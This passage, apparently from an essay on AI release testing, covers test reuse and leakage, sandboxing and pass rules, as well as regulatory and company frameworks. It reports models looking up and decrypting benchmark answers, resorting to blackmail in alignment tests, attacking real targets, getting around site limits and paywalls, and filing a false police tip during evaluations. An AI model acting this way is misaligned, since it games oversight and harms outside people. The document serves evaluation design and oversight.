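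Ten thousand looks at random data is far from normal practice, and the damage from reuse can be small. Dwork and colleagues cite ImageNet, a well-known image recognition competition, as a test that researchers reuse many times. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. But gains on the old test came with even larger gains on the new one, which would be surprising if years of reuse had produced the old gains. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just slightly harder.

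That is reassuring for large tests of average accuracy, but less so for a safety test that allows no failures on a few hundred prompts, because two or three changed answers can decide the result.

### Sealed tests

How much a developer learns from each attempt matters as much as the number of attempts. Dwork and colleagues argue that if what the developer has learned from the test so far fits into k bits, it can take at most 2^k forms. A misleading result that has probability β for a model chosen in advance then has probability at most 2^k × β for a model chosen using what the developer learned.

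Suppose a developer learns only whether the model passed, and stops at the first pass. Before each new attempt, the only possible history is a run of fails, so the results can't have guided the developer towards the particular prompts in the test. Five attempts on the same sealed prompts can therefore raise a 10% risk of passing a bad model to 50% at most, however the developer changes the model in between. Five fresh tests of a bad model give a risk of 41%, so reusing the test is only a little worse. If the developer can read the failed prompts, the risk can approach 100%.

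Sealing a test can also greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. A single sealed set of 390 prompts, with no failures allowed, keeps the total risk over five attempts below 10%, while the same protection took 1,930 prompts when they were fresh.

A developer who hears only "fail" doesn't know what to repair, and a tester can hardly justify keeping a dangerous failure secret. Once the tester reveals it, the next attempt needs an entirely new set of prompts. If the tester replaced only the failed prompts, the rest would be ones the model had already passed.

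Secrecy is also hard to maintain when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the prompts appear in its logs. Either the developer must hand over the weights so that the tester can run the model elsewhere, or the two sides must agree on who may read the logs. The limit on attempts is hard to enforce too, because a developer who practises on close imitations of the sealed test gains extra attempts that nobody counts.

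### Test material that reaches later models

Sealing a test doesn't help once the answers are public. The BrowseComp benchmark measures how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that the benchmark's answers leak through academic papers, blog posts and discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub. A model taking the test can come across them in its search results. Developers also train models on text from the public web, so the same pages can end up in the training data of later models.

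Encrypting a benchmark's answers offers limited protection against a capable model. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answers.

Running a test can leak material from it. Some commercial websites automatically create a permanent page for every search, with the search terms in the page's URL. Agents working on BrowseComp questions therefore left fragments of their searches on the public web, where agents in later runs could find them. The usual formulas treat runs as independent, but here one run can affect the next even though the agents never communicate and the model stays the same.

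Transcripts of alignment tests carry a different risk, because a later model may learn from them how AI systems behave. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail because it took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI character had a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests, although the stories were not about blackmail.

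If such stories can improve a model, published transcripts of AIs blackmailing people might make a later one worse. The experiments did not test this, and a few transcripts among trillions of words may well have no effect. Still, Kutasov and colleagues took care to use models that could not have read about the blackmail scenario, because their initial training had ended before Anthropic published it. Researchers testing newer models no longer have that safeguard.

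A common precaution is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that test authors include in their files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. Anthropic put one at the end of its BrowseComp report. Adding a canary string takes little effort, but the method relies on every developer to run the search, and it doesn't catch a blog post that gives an answer in different words.

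Writing fresh items is safer but more expensive, because someone has to write each item, check its answer and confirm that it is about as hard as the old ones. The last step is difficult. In the ImageNet example, even a careful copy of the original procedure produced a harder test. A developer who compares a new model's score on new items with an old model's score on old items may mistake a change in the test for a change in the model. A developer who has kept the old model can avoid this mistake by running it on the new items too.

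### Traces on other people's systems

An evaluation of an AI agent can also have effects outside the developer's control. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did for such tests, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

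Less dramatic tests have had side effects too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach protected or paid data, and used link-shortening services to evade a web tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

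In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a made-up tip. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam.

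According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Whoever writes such a list has to foresee every harmful action on every page the model might visit, which is hopeless for random web pages.

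Tracing side effects after a test takes a lot of work and time. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had scanned 481 million transcripts in a search for security incidents. One incident from January was discovered only in August. Developers who run tests on the open internet should count this work as part of the effort a test requires.

### Restoring and isolating the test environment

Traces can also spoil the test for later runs. If an agent deletes a file, changes a password or saves a solution to a shared folder, the next agent faces a different task, so the runs are not independent trials.

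The remedy is to save a copy of the whole test environment, called a snapshot, and restore it before each run. The snapshot has to include everything a run can change, such as files, accounts, databases and the agent's own memory. Snapshots take up storage and time, and a tester who always restores the same one can't learn how behaviour changes as traces accumulate. To study that, the tester can start runs from snapshots saved at several stages, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with agents' memories.

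Restoring a snapshot can't undo effects outside the tester's machines. Restoring Claude Haiku 4.5's environment, for example, would not have removed the false tip from police records. A test that might affect outsiders therefore needs to run the agent in a sandbox, an environment with no route to real systems.

Sandboxes also need checking. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a review of recent internal evaluations. The review found no case of a model breaking through the company's sandbox boundary to reach an outside system, but it found configuration mistakes that models had used without compromising anything outside. Anthropic paused evaluations while it worked on the problem, and some training environments stayed paused for weeks.

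Anthropic also added a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Testers who leave out the runs it ends will underestimate the failure rate, because the model was most likely to be misbehaving in those runs.

In October, Anthropic went further and cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Access is to stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

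Isolation also keeps a model from looking up leaked answers, but it makes the test less realistic. Saved copies of websites go out of date, and a form that leads nowhere may allow the model to detect that it is in a test. Differences between simulated and real software caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour. For an agent that will work on the live web, a developer could run most trials in a sandbox and a few on real sites, with a person approving every action that would change something. The live trials would show whether the sandbox results hold on real websites, but they would be slow and expensive, and the model might behave more carefully because it can detect that somebody is checking.

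## Setting the pass rule and deciding when a result lapses

In an ammunition contract, the buyer and the manufacturer can agree on a sampling plan before testing starts. An AI developer usually writes its own plan and judges its own results, so it can change the pass threshold after seeing the scores. The simplest protection is to write down the full pass rule before the first test.

A hypothetical release shows what the rule has to contain. A developer wants to offer a chat assistant through its own service, at about a million queries a day, without releasing the weights. It worries that the assistant might occasionally give medical advice that could injure somebody, and that it might be able to help a user break into industrial control systems. The first worry is about how often the assistant gives such advice in ordinary use, and the second is about what the model can do.

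### Two rules, fixed in advance

| | Dangerous medical advice | Breaking into control systems |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer tests | The released model, with the service's settings | Copies fine-tuned on the task |
| Claim it wants to support | Fewer than one reply in 1,000 contains such advice | No prompt will get the released model to 60% on the test problems |
| Evidence | One reply to each of 3,000 prompts drawn at random from recent traffic | 400 held-out problems, given to the best of five copies |
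| Condition for a pass | No failures | A 95% upper limit below 57%, which is 60% minus a safety margin of 3 points |
| Risk of passing a bad model | At most 5% | At most 5%, if the margin is large enough |
| Attempts | One | One |

Someone has to justify the 60% threshold by arguing that a model scoring at this level would give real help to an attacker, for instance because experts who could carry out such an attack score about 60% themselves. Statistics can't establish this, and adding test problems won't correct the threshold if the argument is wrong.

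The rules allow one attempt because every extra one gives a bad model another chance to pass.

The model has to pass both tests, which doesn't add to the consumer's risk. A model that is too good at breaking into control systems still has to pass the test for that skill, which should happen at most 5% of the time, however well it does on medical advice. The producer's risk, though, grows with the number of tests. If a sound model had a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it would fail at least one about 40% of the time. A developer may then be tempted to combine the results into one score, but 3,000 harmless replies to ordinary users could then offset a dangerous skill that those users never ask about.

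### The sampled replies

Suppose the assistant answers all 3,000 prompts without a failure. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%, so it passes.

At a million queries a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 pieces of dangerous advice a day. The true rate may be far lower, but this test can't rule out 1,000 a day. If the developer finds that unacceptable, the limit is too high. A limit of 100 a day requires about 30,000 prompts without a failure, and a limit of ten a day requires about 300,000.

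The plan also often rejects good models. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 replies is ten times better than the rule demands, yet it would fail the test 26% of the time. Because prompts are cheap, the developer could instead test 6,300 and accept up to two failures. That plan carries the same 5% risk of passing a model that fails once in 1,000 replies, but it rejects the better model less than 3% of the time. However, a developer that finds two failures will want to repair them, and the repaired model will not have been tested.

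### The altered copy

On the control-system problems, the released model scores 35%. The developer fine-tunes five copies, picks the one that scores best on a separate set of problems, and tests it on the held-out set, where it gets 52%.

Whether 52% is far enough below 60% to pass depends on the number of problems. The standard error of a score of 52% on n problems is √(0.52 × 0.48 / n). With 100 problems it is 5.0 points, and the 95% upper limit is 52 + 1.645 × 5.0 = 60.2%, so the copy would fail even without a margin. With the 400 problems in the plan, the standard error is 2.5 points and the upper limit is 56.1%, so the copy passes by 0.9 points.

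The 3-point margin allows for a prompt that works better than fine-tuning. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, the best prompt attack on one model beat the best alteration by 4 points. A margin of 4 would have lowered the limit to 56%, and the copy would have failed. Suppose the developer chose 3 because prompts had never beaten fine-tuning by more than 2 points on its own earlier models. That reason is credible if the developer wrote the margin down beforehand, but not if it chose the margin after seeing the 56.1% result.

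After a pass, the developer doesn't need to know whether fine-tuning revealed the extra 17 points or taught them. If the training taught the copy something, the original's hidden ability is probably below 52%, which makes the pass conservative. The question would matter after a fail, because the developer might then argue that the skill came from the training and would need controls to support that claim.

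A low score from a copy is reassuring only if the training worked. The plan should therefore also require that the same procedure recover an ability the developer has hidden in a similar model.

### Stronger attackers and late changes

The developer also recorded how the copies did with less training. They scored 44% with a quarter of the computing budget, 48% with half and 52% with all of it. If each doubling keeps adding 4 points, an attacker with four times the budget would reach 60%. An attacker could also repeat the training and keep the best copy. If the copies' true scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of 20 will typically be about 3 points above the best of five.

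For a closed service, this attacker exists only if somebody steals the weights. If the developer publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, the attacker is real and the release should fail on the same evidence.

Suppose the developer trains the model for another week to improve its coding, and then gives the 400 problems only to the unaltered version of the new model. Its score rises from 35% to 41%. The standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, so the rise could be due to chance. A developer that waits for clear proof of a change would release the new model based on the old result.

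But if the copy's ability also rose by 6 points, a new copy would score about 58%, with an upper limit of 62%. The old result left a margin of only 0.9 points, and a comparison on 400 problems can't rule out a rise that small, so the developer has to fine-tune new copies.

| Situation | 95% upper limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 52% on 100 problems | 60.2% | Don't release |
| 52% on 400 problems | 56.1% | Release as a closed service |
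| Same result, but attackers can train with four times the budget | about 64% | Don't publish the weights |
| Late training, new copy estimated at 58% | about 62% | Wait for a new test |

The last two rows are projections, and fresh tests could prove either wrong. They are still enough to withhold a pass, because a pass needs evidence in its favour. The 3,000 replies also came from the old model, so the developer has to sample again, though that is much less work.

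### The claim that a pass supports

If the original model passes both tests and the developer ships exactly that model, it can publish something like this:

> This result applies to version 4.1 of the model at 16-bit precision, with the service's current system prompt, tools and filters, in sessions that start with an empty memory. If at least one in 1,000 of its replies to prompts like last month's contained dangerous medical advice that our grader can detect, the model would have had at most a 5% chance of passing our test. We also expect that no prompt will raise its score on our control-system problems to 60%. This is based on copies that our own staff trained, and assumes that prompts beat such training by no more than 3 points. We make no claim about people who can change the weights. The result lapses after six months, or sooner if an event listed below occurs.

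This statement is much narrower than "the model is safe", but an outsider can check each sentence and tell which later events would make it false.

### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an official version of such a rule. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that these companies can follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, including by recalling a model.

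According to the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the Code may proceed with a release only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". For most of these risks, the company has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Each company sets its own limits and has to justify them, and the Code contains no number comparable to the 60% or the 5% in the example.

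It also has to leave a safety margin that accounts for "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments", for capabilities that may improve after the assessment, and for safeguards that people may get around. The 3 points in the example cover only part of the first item. A full margin would be larger, and the example release might not pass with it.

Evaluators must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the misuse scenario they are testing. The Code lists fine-tuning as one method, alongside better prompts, tools and more computing time, but doesn't require it in every case. If the likely attacker can fine-tune, I don't see how a company could meet this condition with prompts alone. Evaluators should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

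Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' practices with this requirement. The methods it records include flexible limits on how much text a model may use in hacking tests and results based on five attempts in tests about weapons, neither of which changes the model's weights.

The rules on changes are more exact. Before release, the company must report the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification "would no longer hold". It must update the report when it has reason to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification, such as a change in capabilities "through further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". If the company changes the model deliberately, it must complete the new assessment "before the change is made available on the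 market". For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

So a company can't test a near-final version, keep training, and rely on the old result if the extra training made a material difference. The weak point is the word "material", because the company makes the first judgement about what counts and has a motive to call a change small. A late retest could delay a launch by 20 business days, which the Code gives as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The example suggests that a better criterion would be to call a change material if it could raise the result to the limit. A model that passed by 0.9 points should then need a new test after almost any further training.

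The Code allows a shortcut for a model that resembles one the company has already assessed. Among other conditions, the newer model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the older one, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. A model that scored 41% where the older one scored 35% would have trouble qualifying. The rule rightly requires the company to show that the models are alike, instead of requiring an evaluator to show that they differ.

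To protect the tests, the company also needs permission to train on inputs or outputs from independent evaluations conducted after a model's release.

### The NIST draft

The newest American guidance doesn't give companies numbers either. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft on test, evaluation, verification and validation, which was open for comment from August to October 2026. The draft sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The resulting "Events" and "Tools" produce data on whatever the organisation wants to measure.

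Marks (2026) points out in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that the draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. That is reasonable for a method meant to fit everything from simple statistical models to AI agents. But a developer who follows it still has to choose a limit, a tolerated risk and a number of attempts, so two developers could both use the method well and accept very different models.

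### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. The company doesn't release models that reach the "High" level "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI is the producer in Dodge's terms, and it sets the consumer's risk itself. A group of its own leaders recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

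Under this framework, a company may still release a model that crosses a capability threshold once it meets stricter conditions, so the threshold works differently from a pass mark. That happened with Astra in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company first judged that the model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, then concluded after more evaluations that it did. It also describes the stronger safeguards for the release. A developer that had stopped testing after the first assessment would have reached a less worrying verdict on the same model, which is a good argument for fixing the amount of elicitation in advance.

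OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox. Before and during internal use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behavior. For external release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. A model needs a review before it moves between stages, so there are at least two acceptance decisions, and a pass for internal use doesn't count as a pass for external release.

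For retesting, OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for the EU Code and a Californian law. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released externally and, in some cases, to models it uses only internally. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework requires updates when a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. OpenAI must also review the framework at least every 12 months.

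Other companies make similar promises. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI alongside OpenAI's. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares such documents and finds that they typically state when and how often evaluations must take place, as well as an intention to evaluate models in a way that "does not underestimate the full capabilities of the model". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that each policy takes its own approach. Outsiders would find it hard to check that intention but easy to check a stated training budget and number of attempts. METR has also written a sample framework that any company may copy, with sections on safety margins and on reassessing a model after material changes.

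### When a result lapses

The two results in the example don't lapse together, because they depend on different things.

| Event | Result from sampled replies | Result from the altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Further training, or a new number format | Lapses | Lapses |
| New system prompt or safety filter | Lapses | Usually stands |
| New tool, such as one that runs code | Lapses | Lapses if the tool could help with the task |
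| New kinds of users or requests | Doesn't cover the new traffic | Stands |
| Somebody publishes a better way to elicit abilities | Stands | Lapses |
| Customers can fine-tune the model | Doesn't cover their versions | Lapses |
| A serious incident that the test should have predicted | Needs review | Needs review |

The row on better elicitation is the easiest to overlook because neither the model nor the service has changed. The copy's score estimated the best performance anyone could get from these weights, and that estimate turned out to be too low. The EU Code also covers this case, listing a material improvement in evaluation methods as one of the grounds for an update. If the weights have been published, the developer can repeat the test but can't withdraw the model in response.

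A developer can also set an expiry date for a result, so that a retest can catch changes nobody noticed, such as a slow drift in what people ask. Each retest of the sampled replies needs prompts drawn from current traffic, because the old prompts can't reveal this drift. The developer can reuse the control-system problems as long as they have stayed secret and out of training.

### Process control

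Even with a good pass rule, testing once before release leaves a lot untested. In a guidebook for government test teams, the US Department of Defense (2025) states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because they produce unpredictable outputs and are sensitive to small changes in input. Developers have three main ways to supplement a single test, and the oldest comes from Dodge.

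In 1969 Dodge distinguished acceptance sampling from what he called acceptance quality control. NIST describes sampling plans as "one-shot deals" that protect against a bad lot in the short run. Acceptance quality control follows the process over many lots. Inspectors test more strictly when a property is important or recent quality has been poor, and less strictly when recent quality has been good. This gives the producer a reason to improve.

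For the invented assistant, the developer could draw 3,000 replies from real traffic every week and chart the number of failures. Suppose the normal rate is one failure in 10,000 replies, and three or more failures in a week set off an alarm. At the normal rate, a false alarm would occur about once in five years. If the rate rose to one in 1,000, the alarm would have a 58% chance of going off in the first week and a 92% chance of going off within three weeks. It would alert the developer to a problem that no test before the release could have revealed, such as a faulty server update.

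Quality control assumes a fairly stable process, and a critic can object that AI development doesn't have one. Telephone parts came off the same line for years, while each new model is built with new data and methods. If so, a developer with a good record would face lighter tests just when a new method had made that record irrelevant.

I think this objection succeeds against using earlier models' records to relax the tests on a new model. It is much weaker against the weekly chart, which follows one model in one service for as long as the service runs. Dodge's principle can also accommodate the objection, because a developer that changes its training method has no record of quality with that method and so should return to the strictest tests.

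A weekly chart does not help with the control-system problems. If one user in ten million asks for an attack on a control system, a sample of 3,000 replies will almost never include that request.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Regulators and engineers have long used safety cases in industries like nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes them for AI, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

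The case for the invented release would start from the claim that the assistant won't give significant help to people who attack control systems. Three arguments would support this claim. The first is that the model isn't capable enough, based on the copy's 52%. The second is that the service's filter blocks such requests, based on red-teaming, and the third is that staff would notice and suspend an attacker's account. The second and third arguments address risks that the copy's score leaves open. For example, the filter would still offer some protection if a new prompting method pushed the model past 60%.

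A company that wants to release a model may write a persuasive safety case regardless of the evidence. A structured argument can also hide how quickly doubts accumulate. If an argument depends on five independent steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 77% chance of holding. Adding separate lines of argument helps less than it appears to if the same prompt defeats both the model's refusals and the filter. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

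The best reply is that a developer without a safety case relies on the same argument but doesn't write it down. In the example, the conclusion depends on prompts beating fine-tuning by at most 3 points, which a reader who sees only "52%, below the threshold of 60%" wouldn't learn. But this reply answers the objection only if someone outside the company reads the case and looks for flaws in it. A company reviewing itself would probably have missed some of the changes that outside reviewers recommended for OpenAI's gpt-oss tests.

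### Staged release

The developer could also offer the assistant to a few users first. Suppose it picks 1% of users at random for 30 days, and they send about 10,000 queries a day, or 300,000 in total. At the highest failure rate consistent with the earlier test, they would receive about ten pieces of dangerous advice a day, compared with 1,000 in a full release. If the developer checks every reply and finds no failures all month, the 95% upper limit falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. The true limit will be somewhat higher, since replies to the same user are not independent and graders miss some failures.

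Real use also turns up failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations". OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks, and gave users more control before it restored limited access. A larger sample on the old evaluations would not have found these failures, because those evaluations didn't cover them.

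The strongest argument against staged release is that it tests the product on people. Even ten pieces of dangerous advice a day can harm those who follow them, and a single successful attack on a power grid could do serious damage before anyone learns that a threshold was too high. A patient attacker may also behave well during the trial and wait for the full release.

These points rule out staged release as a substitute for the copy test. The developer should require a pass on the control-system problems before the first outside user gets access, and use the trial only for failures that are limited in scale and correctable. Users should know they are in a trial, and a person should check the medical replies that the grader flags as doubtful. Under those conditions, a staged release looks better than a full release based on 3,000 prompts, which would expose a hundred times as many people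 to the same uncertainty.

Staged release works poorly for published weights because the developer can't take them back. The EU Code suggests withholding the weights at first and widening access gradually based on monitoring. That gives the developer time to learn how people use the model, but users of a hosted service can't alter the weights as freely as people who have downloaded them. The trial would therefore reveal little about what outsiders could do by retraining the model, and the developer would still have to test copies it has retrained itself to find out.
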